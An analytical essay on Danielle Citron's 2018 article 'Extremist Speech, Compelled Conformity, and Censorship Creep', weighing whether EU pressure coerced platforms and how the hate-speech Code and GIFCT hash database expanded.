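# Danielle Keats Citron's "Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep" (2018)

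## What was Citron responding to, and were the platforms coerced?

In *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (Notre Dame Law Review, 2018), the American law professor Danielle Keats Citron argued that European officials had used threats of legislation to make the big American platforms remove more extremist and hateful speech. Because platforms apply their rules worldwide, she wrote, users everywhere became subject to European speech norms. She expected the removals to spread to political criticism and news, and called that spread "censorship creep".

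Citron, then at the University of Maryland, had spent years pressing platforms to act against online abuse. She disclosed in a footnote that she sat on Twitter's Trust and Safety Council and advised Facebook on nonconsensual pornography. Neither company paid her, and she stated that she had used no confidential information from either. In a shorter version of the article, published in 2017 by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, she worded the coercion claim a little more boldly. She wrote in the law review that one could only reasonably understand the platforms' changes as the product of government coercion, while in the Cato version she called the coercion "the fact".

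### Private rules and public law

A platform's staff and software enforce its terms of service without a court, and they usually remove violating posts worldwide. Citron contrasted this with a court order, which she took to reach only material viewed in the court's own territory. An official who wants something removed everywhere may therefore do better to report it as a breach of the terms of service than to sue. British police had reported material this way since 2010, and their referral unit had secured the removal of 249,091 items by 2015. British officials said they did not need formal legal notices because the companies were so cooperative.

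Lawyers call it collateral censorship when one private party silences another because the government has given it a reason to. A platform loses almost nothing by deleting one user's post and may lose a lot by keeping it up, so even a modest government threat can lead it to delete the post.

The threat's credibility depends on the law behind it. The First Amendment binds Congress, though not private companies, and American courts strike down nearly all laws that single out a viewpoint. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker intends violence that is both likely and imminent. Most extremist propaganda falls well short of that standard. *Three Constitutional Thickets*, a paper on regulating violent extremism online, says the Constitution probably protects even the Christchurch mosque attacker's video. European states also recognise a right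 to free expression, but they may restrict it in proportion to a legitimate aim. In an example Citron gives, the European Court of Human Rights in 2009 upheld a Belgian member of parliament's conviction for anti-immigrant leaflets.

### From Lieberman to the German fines

In May 2008, Senator Joseph Lieberman demanded that Google's YouTube remove hundreds of Al-Qaeda training videos. YouTube removed eighty for violating its terms of service and left many others up. In Citron's view, YouTube could safely refuse to remove the rest because Congress could hardly have passed a law to back Lieberman's demand.

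European governments were better placed to press the platforms. After the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015, President François Hollande of France called for a law that would make platforms criminally liable for their users' extremist content, and the French interior minister went to Silicon Valley to talk to executives. Gunmen attacked Paris again in November. On 3 December 2015 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, launched the EU Internet Forum. There, officials and the police agency Europol met Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube to develop what the Commission called a "joint, voluntary approach" to terrorist incitement and hate speech. Citron also dates the Brussels attacks to late 2015, but they took place in March 2016. According to the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), EU ministers responded to them by calling for closer cooperation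 with the companies. If anything, the correct date helps Citron's case, because it means the companies came under new political pressure two months before the first big concession.

That concession was the Code of Conduct of 31 May 2016. Meyer (2016), in *Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Microsoft Sign Hate Speech Agreement*, reported that day that the four companies had promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove what broke the rules. They also promised that their terms of service would clearly prohibit hateful conduct. The Code followed a 2008 EU decision on racism in defining hate speech as public incitement to violence or hatred against people on grounds of race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. But the companies were to check reports against their own rules first and against national law only "where necessary". Two digital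 rights groups, EDRi and Access Now, complained that the Commission had shut them out of the negotiations, and walked out of the Forum. They objected that the Code put the law second to terms of service, so the companies might well remove lawful but controversial posts.

The same four companies made a second concession on 5 December 2016, when they announced that they would pool digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos so that each could spot copies of what another had banned. Officials and others had urged this for some time, but executives had rejected the idea in mid-2016 because they saw no agreement on what "terrorist speech" meant and feared that governments would use the pool against critics. On 6 December the Commission published its first review of the Code, *Fighting illegal online hate speech* (2016), which found that the companies had reviewed only 40 percent of reports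 within 24 hours and had removed 28 percent of the reported material. Věra Jourová, the justice commissioner, had already warned that the companies would have to move fast if they wanted to convince her that "the non-legislative approach can work".

In 2017 the threats grew more specific. After attacks in London, the British prime minister Theresa May and the French president Emmanuel Macron proposed fining platforms that failed to remove extremist propaganda, and asked for automated tools to stop it before publication. Germany passed a law, the Network Enforcement Act, that gave large platforms 24 hours after a complaint to delete manifestly unlawful posts, with fines of up to €50 million. (Citron gives fifty-seven million euros, which appears to be the dollar equivalent.) Google and Facebook meanwhile announced more automated detection and more moderators.

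### The argument for coercion

Citron bases her case on this sequence. Each concession came soon after a threat, and the companies announced the database a day before a report that they surely knew would be bad. The threats were believable because several European countries already banned hate speech, and Germany soon showed it would legislate. Resisting was also risky, since a strict liability law could make hosting users' posts prohibitively expensive.

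She then compares 2016 with earlier changes in platform rules. In interviews from 2010 and 2011 that she and a co-author drew on, safety staff said their companies banned hate speech out of a sense of corporate responsibility and because advertisers and advocacy groups wanted it. Campaigners began pressing the platforms about nonconsensual pornography in 2011, but the large platforms changed their rules only after prominent people whose nude images had been posted protested in 2014. The campaigners could embarrass a company and perhaps drive away some of its users, whereas governments could make it ruinous for a company to ignore them and got the changes they wanted in months.

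This is also why Citron refuses to call the changes an instance of the "Brussels Effect". The legal scholar Anu Bradford gave that name to companies' tendency to follow EU law in all their operations because one strict standard is cheaper than many different ones. In data privacy and antitrust, where this has happened, companies make a commercial calculation about an existing law. Citron argues that the platforms made these changes in response to threats, and that efficiency played no part.

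I think she draws that line too sharply, a critic might say, and with some reason: two decisions are tangled together here.

A company first decides whether to satisfy the Commission, and then whether to do so for European users only or for everyone. Threats may explain the first decision but not the second, since the companies could have blocked posts in Europe alone. Bradford's account fits the second decision rather well, because a single worldwide rulebook is cheaper to run.

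### Other reasons the platforms may have had

All of Citron's evidence that the platforms were coerced comes from public statements and the timing of events. She had no internal emails showing why executives agreed to change their policies, and they could have had other reasons.

One objection to the claim of coercion is that the companies already wanted much of what the Code required. Google said on the day the Code came out that it had always prohibited illegal hate speech, and the IHRA described the Code as largely a continuation of existing efforts. Company statements made alongside a regulator prove little, because a coerced company would say the same things, but Citron's own history also supports the objection. Facebook had banned hate speech years before, while Twitter, by her account, refused to until 2016. So at Facebook and YouTube, the Code mainly changed the speed of review and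 gave the Commission the job of checking it. Citron also treats the evidence unevenly. She accepts what safety staff told interviewers about their motives in 2010 and 2011, but discounts what the companies said about theirs in 2016. Private interviews may deserve more trust than press releases, but neither records how the decision was made.

The timing of the database announcement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Commission's critical review dealt with hate speech, and a database of terrorist videos would not have improved those figures. The announcement was more likely aimed at the EU Internet Forum, which did deal with terrorist material. The Commission praised the database in a press release about the Forum on 8 December. In any case, the timing of the announcement is little evidence of why the companies took on the project.

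Citron's examples from 2017 are her weakest evidence of coercion. AT&T and Johnson & Johnson pulled their advertising from YouTube that March because of hateful videos, and one of the four steps Google announced in June was to remove advertising from objectionable videos, as an advertiser would want. Facebook announced its 3,000 extra reviewers in early May, after users had broadcast killings and suicides on its live video service and before Theresa May and Emmanuel Macron published their joint plan.

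The advertisers' revolt can't explain what the companies did in 2016, though, because it had not happened yet. Their reversal on the database is still hard to explain without government pressure. In June executives objected to it on principle, but by December they had dropped their objections, even though nobody had settled what "terrorist speech" meant. Even here the industry was divided, since Microsoft was already funding research into the technology. Most plausibly, some of the companies had already partly chosen this course, and official threats determined how fast the companies moved and how closely the Commission watched them.

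### What the subpoenaed documents add

The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) contains internal documents of the kind Citron lacked. The committee's Republican majority staff wrote it using material subpoenaed from technology companies. They conclude that the EU's codes were "neither voluntary nor consensus-driven", and they write like prosecutors throughout.

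Some of the documents do support that conclusion. Staff of Jourová, by then a Commission vice-president, called the EU's separate code on disinformation "a bridge to legislation" in their notes of a 2021 meeting with TikTok. In June 2023 a Google employee wrote that the company didn't "really have a choice" about joining a new working group. While revising the hate-speech Code in 2023, the Commission deleted a sentence about its voluntary nature and replaced a promise of "best efforts" on transparency with a firmer commitment.

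But very little of this evidence bears on 2016. The internal documents on the codes begin in 2020, and for the earlier period the House Judiciary Committee relies on the same public warning from Jourová that Citron quoted. The Google email concerns the disinformation code, not the hate-speech one. The committee also quotes a Commission official telling companies in 2024 that refusing to join the disinformation code could count against them. This was already public, because the preamble to the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, states that regulators may take an unexplained refusal into account.

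Thomas (2026), in *Is the EU really censoring Americans, interfering in elections*, reported that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the allegations "pure nonsense" and "completely unfounded". In the same article, Claes de Vreese, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, said that the Dutch regulator had published one of the supposedly secret meetings online, and that platforms which apply EU rules to Americans do so by choice. Kaye (2026), a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, rejected similar charges from the State Department outright in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*. These are fair answers to the claim that Europe set out to silence Americans, but they don't explain the Google email or the edited draft, which are the documents that matter for judging whether "voluntary" was an honest description.

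### The Code under the Digital Services Act

On 20 January 2025 the Commission brought a revised Code under the Digital Services Act. The Act lets the Commission invite very large platforms that share a serious risk to draw up codes, as the law firm Covington (2025) explained. Those platforms must in any case assess and reduce such risks, and can be fined up to six percent of worldwide turnover if they don't. Following the Code may now count as a suitable way to reduce the risk, according to the European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025). Twelve services, including X, signed the Code.

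The promises themselves changed less. Signatories must still review most reports within 24 hours, and now aim to review two-thirds in that time. Approved outside groups test them every year for up to six weeks. Companies judge reports by their own policies "and/or" the applicable law. Mor and Shany criticise this as muddled in *Something Old, Something New*, and want legislators, not companies, to decide what counts as illegal hate speech. BIPT, one of the Belgian regulators, says regulators can encourage a signatory that persistently falls short to take further measures.

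This partly supports and partly weakens the coercion argument. The law that officials had hinted at did arrive, so the companies were right to take the hints seriously. But in 2016 they had only Jourová's warning and nothing to appeal against, whereas the pressure now has a published legal basis. A platform can decline the Code, explain why, reduce the risk in some other way, and challenge a fine in court.

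### Informal pressure in American law

Citron notes that American courts treat threats of this kind as a constitutional problem, citing *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015). The sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, had written to credit card companies demanding that they stop processing payments for ads on Backpage, a site known for sex-related listings. A federal appeals court found that he was threatening the companies to suppress speech, and ordered an injunction against him.

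The Supreme Court took up the question twice in 2024. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, it held unanimously that the gun-rights group had a plausible claim against a New York financial regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the group because of its advocacy. The Court said officials may try to persuade, but may not use the threat of government power to punish or suppress views they dislike. It gave considerable weight to the regulator's direct authority over the insurers. Jourová's authority over the platforms was less clear, because the Commission proposes EU laws but cannot pass them alone. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), a federal appeals court found no coercion in a senator's letter to Amazon, partly because a single senator has no power to penalise anyone.

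*Murthy v. Missouri* shows how hard it is to prove causation, even with a large record of emails between officials and platforms. Two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing to seek an injunction because they had not tied particular removals of their posts to particular officials, and because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun tightening their rules before much of the contact took place. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that at least one user had shown the link and that the officials had crossed into coercion. Citron was writing history, not seeking an injunction, so she does not need to meet the majority's standard. But she faces the same difficulty, because when a company has its own motives, a removal that follows a threat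 does not show that the threat caused it.

She also described American officials as proceeding "with a light touch", citing the Obama White House's reluctance to legislate. That part of her contrast between the United States and Europe is now out of date. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and Apple removed it the same day. The remaining difference is that an American speaker can ask a court to apply *Vullo*, if the speaker can first establish standing under *Murthy*.

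## Why did she expect removal to spread beyond its purpose?

Citron adapted the term "censorship creep" from "function creep," which engineers use when people put a tool built for one job to other uses. She uses it to mean the expansion of speech policies beyond their original goals, usually in steps so small that nobody reviews them.

Citron expected removal to spread as the work of American "fusion centers" had. Federal, state and local agencies set up these centers to share intelligence about terrorism, then gradually expanded their work to cover all crimes, threats and hazards. In earlier work with the law professor Frank Pasquale, Citron had concluded that this expansion added little security, reduced people's privacy, discouraged lawful speech and drew resources away from intelligence work. A Senate subcommittee largely agreed in 2012.

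The comparison fits platforms only in part. A fusion center has a budget to justify, so its staff benefit when its mission widens, whereas a platform pays for every extra moderator and earns nothing by deleting posts its users like. If platform removals spread, the pressure should come mostly from officials who see a working removal system and ask platforms to use it for one more purpose. Citron's three causes (vague definitions, global deletion and opacity) are best read as reasons a platform would agree. Evelyn Douek extended the idea in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), where she worried that joint removal efforts by platforms would keep spreading to new kinds of content without adequate oversight.

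### What "inciting hatred" could cover

Citron argues that the Code of Conduct's definition of hate speech is ambiguous because it refers to inciting "hatred". A post that calls members of a religion vermin clearly fits, but a moderator could also apply the phrase to criticism of Catholics for covering up child abuse by priests, to attacks on Islamic fundamentalism for its treatment of women, or to posts in which members of a minority expose the racism they face. In September 2016, Facebook temporarily blocked Shaun King, a Black Lives Matter activist and journalist, after he posted a racist email he had received.

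The American delegation under Eleanor Roosevelt raised this worry in the 1940s, when governments were drafting the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It argued that dictators could use the same definition against dissenters.

In King's case, a moderator misread a rule and no government was involved, so it is evidence of error, not censorship creep. Citron's better example is Jourová, the EU justice commissioner. In December 2016, Jourová faulted the companies for failing to remove "online radicalisation, illegal hate speech [and] fake news", though the Code covered only illegal hate speech. Six months earlier, Jourová had answered critics of the Code's definition of illegal hate speech by citing the EU's 2008 decision on racism, the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and national law.

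Officials did go on to pursue false news, but through a separate code on disinformation, which the Commission launched in 2018, rather than by stretching the word "hatred". Citron was right about what officials would target but less right about the mechanism, because a tighter definition of hate speech would not have prevented a second code.

She also points to the twelve groups that reported posts for the Commission's first review. The platforms removed about 60 percent of what some groups reported and about 5 percent of what others did, and Citron infers that the groups had very different ideas of hate speech. She may be right, but the groups also worked in different countries and languages, and platforms don't moderate every language equally well. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, describes a later test in which platforms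 assessed 98 percent of the posts reported in Estonia and Slovakia and 2 percent of those reported in Romania, a gap that disagreement about definitions can't explain.

### The handbook on "borderline" content

Citron's expectation can be checked against the longer record of the EU Internet Forum. By 2019, the Forum's participants were also discussing child sexual abuse, right-wing extremism and "the radicalising effect of violent political discourse", according to the Regional Cooperation Council's *Fighting terrorism online*. By 2023, the Forum had a handbook on "borderline" content, meaning material that is legal, or breaks no platform rule, but that extremists may exploit.

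The House Judiciary Committee describes the handbook as a 72-page guide to censoring lawful speech. Its categories include populist rhetoric, "anti-government/anti-EU" content, political satire and "meme subculture". The list is alarming in light of Citron's 2018 warning that removal would spread beyond its purpose.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry-founded body, contributed a paper to the handbook that treats the categories differently. *Borderline Content* (Saltman and Hunt, 2023) sets nearly every category beside its legitimate uses. For instance, extremists use satire to avoid moderation, but other people use it to mock politicians. Saltman and Hunt describe the handbook as non-binding and add that "borderline" should not be a moral designation. They also compared the published rules of GIFCT's 22 member companies with 14 categories of borderline content.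 All 22 protected criticism of governments and elites, and those that acted against satire or nationalist rhetoric did so only when a post also broke another rule.

That is hard to reconcile with the committee's account of a censorship manual, though a survey of published rules can't show what moderators did. The Commission's notes on a Forum workshop in September 2022 are stronger evidence for the committee. They define borderline content as "a combination of disinformation/conspiracy theories and hate speech", give "anti-establishment" and "anti-COVID measures" speech as examples, and call for platforms to downrank such posts and stop them from earning money. This working document repeats Jourová's mixture from 2016. At the workshop, Google and YouTube reported that they were working on thresholds for demoting such content. But YouTube had published a post about reducing borderline content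 in 2019, so the idea did not come from the workshop.

Some on the European side dislike the "borderline" category. A summary of a practitioners' meeting, published by the European Commission (2024), warned that deleting borderline posts can backfire by undermining trust in platforms and institutions. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, calls the term unhelpful and proposes "implicit extremist content" instead, which seems no easier to define. EDRi (2026), the digital rights network that left the Forum's talks in 2016, says the House report misrepresents legitimate policymaking.

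The agenda of a counterterrorism forum did expand to include lawful political speech, so there was censorship creep in what officials asked about and encouraged. Nobody has shown that a platform removed satire or criticism of the EU because of the handbook. The workshop notes call for demotion, which is less severe than the removal Citron had in mind.

### Did the deadline make deletion the default?

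Citron's second cause has two parts. She expected platforms to delete whenever they were in doubt, and she expected each deletion to apply worldwide.

The first expectation follows from the lopsided incentives behind collateral censorship, which the 24-hour deadline strengthens because reviewing a post properly takes time. The Commission's monitoring rounds give a rough check. In each round, civil society groups reported posts they considered illegal and recorded what the platforms did. Twelve groups took part in the first round and 36 in the seventh, and Michalon found that no further round had taken place by March 2025.

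| Monitoring round | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported items removed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| Spring 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| Late 2017 | 82% | 70% |
| Late 2018 | 89% | 72% |
| Late 2019 | 90% | 71% |
| Spring 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| Spring 2022 | 64% | 64% |

Removals more than doubled in about a year, as one would expect if official pressure worked, but the figures are inconsistent with platforms deleting by default. Removals then levelled off, and even at the peak, platforms left up more than a quarter of the posts that specialist groups had reported as illegal. By 2022, they were also reviewing reports much more slowly.

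The official figures probably overstate the platforms' performance, too. Companies knew roughly when each round would happen, and one participant told Michalon that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the relevant departments during the tests. When the groups ran their own unannounced rounds, the platforms mostly did worse. In a continuous exercise in 2023 and 2024, with between 1,700 and 7,200 cases per platform, most companies fell well short of their promises, and the everyday problem for these groups was neglect.

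The monitoring rounds count against Citron's prediction of automatic deletion, but they don't measure wrongful removal, which is what she feared. Specialist groups believed every post in the sample was illegal. The 72 percent removal rate could include no wrongful removals or a great many, depending on how often the groups were right. Nobody sent the platforms a matching set of lawful but offensive posts to see how many they would remove. To measure wrongful removal, a researcher would need a random sample of the posts the platforms deleted and a lawyer to review it.

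### Can a court order removal everywhere?

Citron uses an example to show how a removal can apply worldwide. Suppose France successfully prosecutes someone for a post inciting violence against Muslims. The authorities use the court order to ask a platform to block the post, and the platform blocks it in France. If someone instead reports the same post under the terms of service and the platform finds a violation, it removes the post worldwide without any court ruling.

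Citron's footnotes include a case in which France asked Facebook to remove a photograph of victims of the attack on the Bataclan concert hall. The picture broke French law but not Facebook's own rules, so Facebook blocked it only in France.

Citron's footnotes also cite a news report of an Austrian ruling to illustrate what terms of service might do to criticism of politicians, but in that case a court ordered the removal under national law. In 2016 a Facebook user posted a comment calling Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, a leader of the Austrian Greens, a traitor and a corrupt oaf. She sued, and Facebook blocked the comment in Austria. In May 2017 a Vienna appeals court ruled that Facebook had to delete it for users abroad as well.

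The dispute reached the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* in October 2019 that the EU's e-commerce directive does not prevent a national court from ordering a platform to remove a post worldwide, as long as the order respects international law. The order may also cover identical copies, and posts that convey essentially the same message if the platform can find them without making a fresh legal judgment. According to the House Judiciary Committee, German courts read Germany's 2017 network enforcement law as requiring global removal, because users could get around a local block with a virtual private network.

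So Citron's premise that local courts can order only local blocking is wrong as a general statement. Part of her contrast between courts and platforms still holds. The EU court permitted worldwide orders without requiring them, and a judge must give reasons and the losing side can appeal, whereas platforms routinely remove posts worldwide under their own rules. But the Austrian case should trouble anyone who thinks proper legal process would solve the problem, because a court ordered the worldwide removal of an insult to a politician.

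### Reports that leave no official record

Citron's third cause is that the public can't object to censorship creep it can't see. Going to court creates a record of a government's request. If an official instead reports a post through a platform's complaint system, the person who posted it may learn that it was removed but has no official way to find out who asked. The transparency reports that companies published at the time mostly counted formal legal requests.

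The British police unit whose referrals led to the 249,091 removals had a remit that included "nonviolent extremism". (Citron dates the removals to 2010 to 2015, but the police announcement she cites is from December 2016, when the count was nearing 250,000, so the total probably covers another year.) Europol set up its own unit in 2015. Platforms removed 91 percent of what it reported, and Europol called their compliance voluntary.

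These totals are public, which weakens the charge of secrecy a little, but outsiders can't examine the reported material itself. A removal rate of 91 percent may mean that Europol's officers reported only obvious terrorist propaganda, or that moderators seldom question police reports. The rate for civil society groups in the first monitoring round was 28 percent, but they were reporting hate speech, which is harder to judge, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

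Michalon reports that in several of the groups' own exercises, platforms were markedly more likely to remove posts when a group's staff reported them through the special channel for "trusted flaggers" than when the same staff posed as ordinary users. If who sends a report can change the outcome, it matters whether the sender is a government, and Citron is right to want that on the record.

### The harms, and the benefits she grants

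Citron acknowledges that removal could do good. It might keep an Al-Qaeda video from someone who would otherwise attack a synagogue with a gun, stop a beheading video from spreading, take down a kill list of American soldiers before anyone acted on it, or reduce the number of people who join ISIS.

She weighs this against the loss of news and political criticism, which citizens need to govern themselves, and the loss of counterspeech, meaning argument that answers hateful views. Her main example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas congregation notorious for its hatred of gay people. In 2009 Phelps-Roper began tweeting the church's views and drew a large following. Some of the strangers who argued with her learned its doctrines and pointed out inconsistencies she had never noticed. She came to reject the church's views and now speaks against bigotry.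 If Twitter had suspended her early on, those conversations would not have happened.

It is a good story, but it is about one person, who was unusually open. Citron's other evidence is mixed. She cites *The ISIS Twitter Census* (2015), in which J.M. Berger and Jonathon Morgan warned that isolating ISIS supporters could close off "potential exit ramps" and speed up the radicalisation of people who still joined them. But they also found that suspensions limited the group's reach. She also mentions a program by Jigsaw, a Google offshoot, that showed links to videos rebutting ISIS to people who searched for phrases related to the group. The program responds to search terms, so it can run just as well after YouTube has deleted the ISIS videos.

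She adds that removal can deepen grievances, because people who cannot complain openly may feel persecuted. A UN plan on violent extremism includes a similar point about blocking. Removing a suspect's posts also deprives investigators of evidence.

### Lost evidence of war crimes

The last of these harms is the best documented, although Citron was thinking of terrorism cases and the known losses mostly concern wars. In the summer of 2017, after YouTube introduced software to detect extremist videos, it took down thousands of clips that Syrians had uploaded to document atrocities. It restored many after protests. That August the International Criminal Court relied heavily on videos from social media when it issued a warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of 33 killings.

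For *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 items of online content cited in its reports and found that 619 of them, or 11 percent, were no longer online. The Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of the war, had catalogued nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos by June 2020 and could no longer find 21 percent of them online.

Those are large losses, but not every "unavailable" video was wrongly deleted. Some uploaders removed their own videos, perhaps out of fear, and some clips were propaganda, though propaganda may be evidence too. Archived copies also survive deletion, so the worst losses are videos that software blocked before anyone could save them, and nobody can count those. The Code is not much to blame, since it dealt with hate speech and the material removed was mainly terrorist or graphic. Still, rules against terrorist propaganda led to the removal of work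 by people documenting victims of terrorism, much as Citron had warned would happen to news.

### Can removal help people speak?

The benefits Citron listed in 2018 all concerned preventing violence. She left out the people whom abuse drives offline, but returned to them later. In *Empowering Speech by Moderating It*, Citron and Penney (2024) argue that removing abuse can produce more speech, because the targets of abuse otherwise fall silent. They describe "Joan", a recent law graduate whose tormentor secretly filmed her in a hotel bathroom and sent the video to her colleagues. She closed her Facebook account and took down her LinkedIn profile. Citron had interviewed more than sixty people who had suffered such violations, and nearly all had become less willing to express themselves.

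Penney also surveyed 1,296 American adults about a hypothetical law against online harassment. About 87 percent said they would speak and write online as much as before or more, and women were more likely than men to say they would engage more. Respondents were only predicting how they would react, and the 87 percent includes people who expected no change. The survey is therefore better evidence that such a law would silence few people than that it would lead many to speak more.

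The two positions are mostly compatible. The 2024 essay deals with stalking, threats and intimate images, which have identifiable victims and fairly tight definitions. The Code's concept of "hatred" against a group is much looser. Citron and Penney also hold that government should not tell platforms which views to carry, which fits Citron's objection to the Commission.

Citron and Penney want Congress to withdraw legal immunity from sites that deliberately solicit abuse or leave up material they know, or have reason to know, is abusive. A cautious company might well respond by deleting anything doubtful, which is the collateral censorship Citron described in 2018. She would presumably answer that a public statute with narrow terms, applied by courts, is better than a commissioner's warning, which is a fair but partial answer.

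The other difficulty is harder to answer. If abuse silences the individuals it targets, hate speech may silence some members of the groups it targets, and the 2018 article never weighs that lost speech against the speech lost to removal. It also raises the concern that removal will stop disaffected people from letting off steam, while the 2024 essay objects when others excuse threats and doxing (publishing someone's private details) as blowing off steam. These positions don't contradict each other, because angry talk about a grievance is different from a threat to a named woman. But a great deal of hate speech falls between the two, and Citron's two works support different conclusions about it.

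## How does the shared database work, and has it expanded?

The database that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced in December 2016 stores hashes, the digital fingerprints that software computes from videos and pictures, rather than the files themselves. In 2017 the four companies founded GIFCT, which now runs the database. Citron thought the database more dangerous than the Code of Conduct, because a report under the Code concerns one post on one platform, while an entry in the database can keep a video off many platforms at once.

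### Exact copies and near copies

An exact (or "cryptographic") hash identifies a single file. MD5, one of the algorithms in use, turns a file of any length into a string of 128 ones and zeros. Identical files always produce the same string, but if someone changes one pixel or saves the video again at lower quality, the new string bears no resemblance to the old one. In *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, GIFCT's technology director, Thorley (2023), wrote that exact hashes take little computing power and rarely match the wrong file, but miss every altered copy.

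A perceptual hash gives similar strings to images that look similar. A simplified version shrinks a frame to eight squares and measures the brightness of each, from 0 for black to 255 for white. It then writes 1 for every square brighter than the frame's average and 0 for the rest.

| Image | Brightness of the eight squares | Average | Hash | Digits that differ from the propaganda frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
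| Frame from a propaganda video | 200, 180, 60, 40, 190, 70, 50, 170 | 120 | 11001001 | 0 |
| The same frame in a news report, a little darker, with a bright caption over one square | 190, 170, 55, 35, 180, 65, 210, 160 | 133 | 11001011 | 1 |
| An unrelated picture | 30, 210, 190, 50, 60, 200, 180, 40 | 120 | 01100110 | 6 |

If the platform counts two hashes as a match when they differ in at most two digits, the news report matches and the unrelated picture doesn't. PDQ, an image algorithm that Facebook developed and the database supports, uses 256 digits, and a common cut-off is about 31 differing digits. A looser cut-off catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

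The match with the news report is technically correct because the picture is the same, but the hash contains nothing about the reporter's commentary or who posted the clip. An algorithm that compares videos frame by frame could find a ten-second excerpt inside a longer news report, while one that makes a single fingerprint of the whole video would probably miss it.

### From one platform's upload to another's decision

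Suppose moderators at one member company find an ISIS recruitment video. They check it against GIFCT's inclusion criteria, compute its hashes and add them to the database, with labels for the type of content and the group behind it. They don't share the video or any information about the person who uploaded it.

When someone later uploads a copy to a second company's platform, software there computes the file's hash and compares it with the database. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, the platform sends a match to a human reviewer, who confirms it and acts under that company's rules. The reviewer can also leave feedback, visible to other members, on whether the hash belongs in the database. GIFCT does not dictate how a company uses the hashes, and adding a hash does not automatically remove content from other companies' platforms.

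This design protects users' privacy, but it makes mistakes hard to find. GIFCT (2022) explained that it has no access to the original material, so it depends on the contributing company to check what a hash stands for. Once that company deletes its copy, as privacy law may require, nobody can check the hash until another copy turns up. Some companies have removed hashes they could no longer verify, but GIFCT's general policy was to keep them, so that platforms could still catch new uploads.

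### What Citron and others feared

The companies promised to share only "the most extreme and egregious terrorist images and videos", but Citron objected that nobody had explained what this meant. YouTube's own rules covered content intended to recruit for terrorist organisations, while Twitter's covered direct or indirect violent threats. She expected governments to exploit the vagueness by asking companies to include other graphic material, and perhaps videos of political protests. A British security minister had already argued that platforms should block "unsavoury" material even when it was legal.

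Supporters of the database pointed to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hashing software for images of child sexual abuse. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit, runs the PhotoDNA database, and Citron accepted that it had not become a tool for suppressing anything else. But she thought the comparison failed. Child abuse images are illegal whatever the context, and an expert body manages the list. An execution video may be propaganda on one page and news, or an argument against the killers, on another. Tech Against Terrorism's *understanding hash list sizes* adds a practical difference: efforts against other online harms have had decades of established law and investment behind them, and the response to terrorist material is still at an early stage. (Tech Against Terrorism is a UN-backed initiative that advises platforms.)

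Citron is right that the hash leaves out the information the decision should depend on. Hany Farid, the computer scientist who worked on PhotoDNA, offered the companies a similar system for terrorist images and was puzzled when they declined, since it would do what they were "already doing, faster, cheaper" and with fewer errors. His argument works for copies that supporters post to spread the original, but it doesn't help the journalist.

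Citron drew several of her other concerns from Emma Llansó, then at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington. Llansó warned in December 2016 that small companies would lack the resources to review every match and might simply delete whatever the database flagged. She also expected governments to target the database, because an official who got one video listed could suppress it across the web. Citron added that even large companies might stop checking matches once they trusted one another's judgment. A speaker whose legitimate video was added to the database would find it "difficult, if not impossible" to discover why it kept disappearing.

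In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, the legal scholar evelyn douek accepted that platforms sometimes need to cooperate, particularly when small ones lack the means to act alone. But she argued that joint systems make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a decision and let the most powerful companies set the standards for everyone else.

The case for cooperation is strongest just after an attack. *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* (Kramer, 2022) was written a week after a gunman murdered ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Twitch had cut off his livestream within two minutes, but copies still appeared on other sites. The press was complaining that platforms cooperated too little, which is the opposite of Citron's worry.

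### How the criteria widened

The database originally accepted only images and videos from groups on a UN sanctions list, which GIFCT's recent reports identify as the list for Al-Qaida and ISIS. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, GIFCT's members began to include footage that attackers had made of their own violence.

The next expansion followed a review in 2021. GIFCT (2021) called attackers' manifestos "but one example" of harmful content that the database "can and must evolve to address". It then added manifestos, links to terrorist material and the branded publications of violent extremist groups. GIFCT now calls the database's criteria a behaviour-based framework. Companies can label an item by the listed group behind it, the kind of behaviour it involves or the attack it shows.

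Each of these steps is easy to defend, and together they took the database well beyond its original limit, which is how Citron said censorship creep would happen. The database may expand further. According to GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups*, the experts who reviewed the criteria in 2024 were to look for gaps and "put forward suggestions for expansion". Another group, planned for 2026, was to consider audio and the sharing of links.

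The contents have grown much less than the criteria. The middle column comes from GIFCT (2025), the report on the previous year.

| | Late 2022 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 2.1 million | 2.3 million | 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | 370,000 | 408,000 | 408,000 |
| Distinct images | 280,000 | 330,000 | 329,000 |
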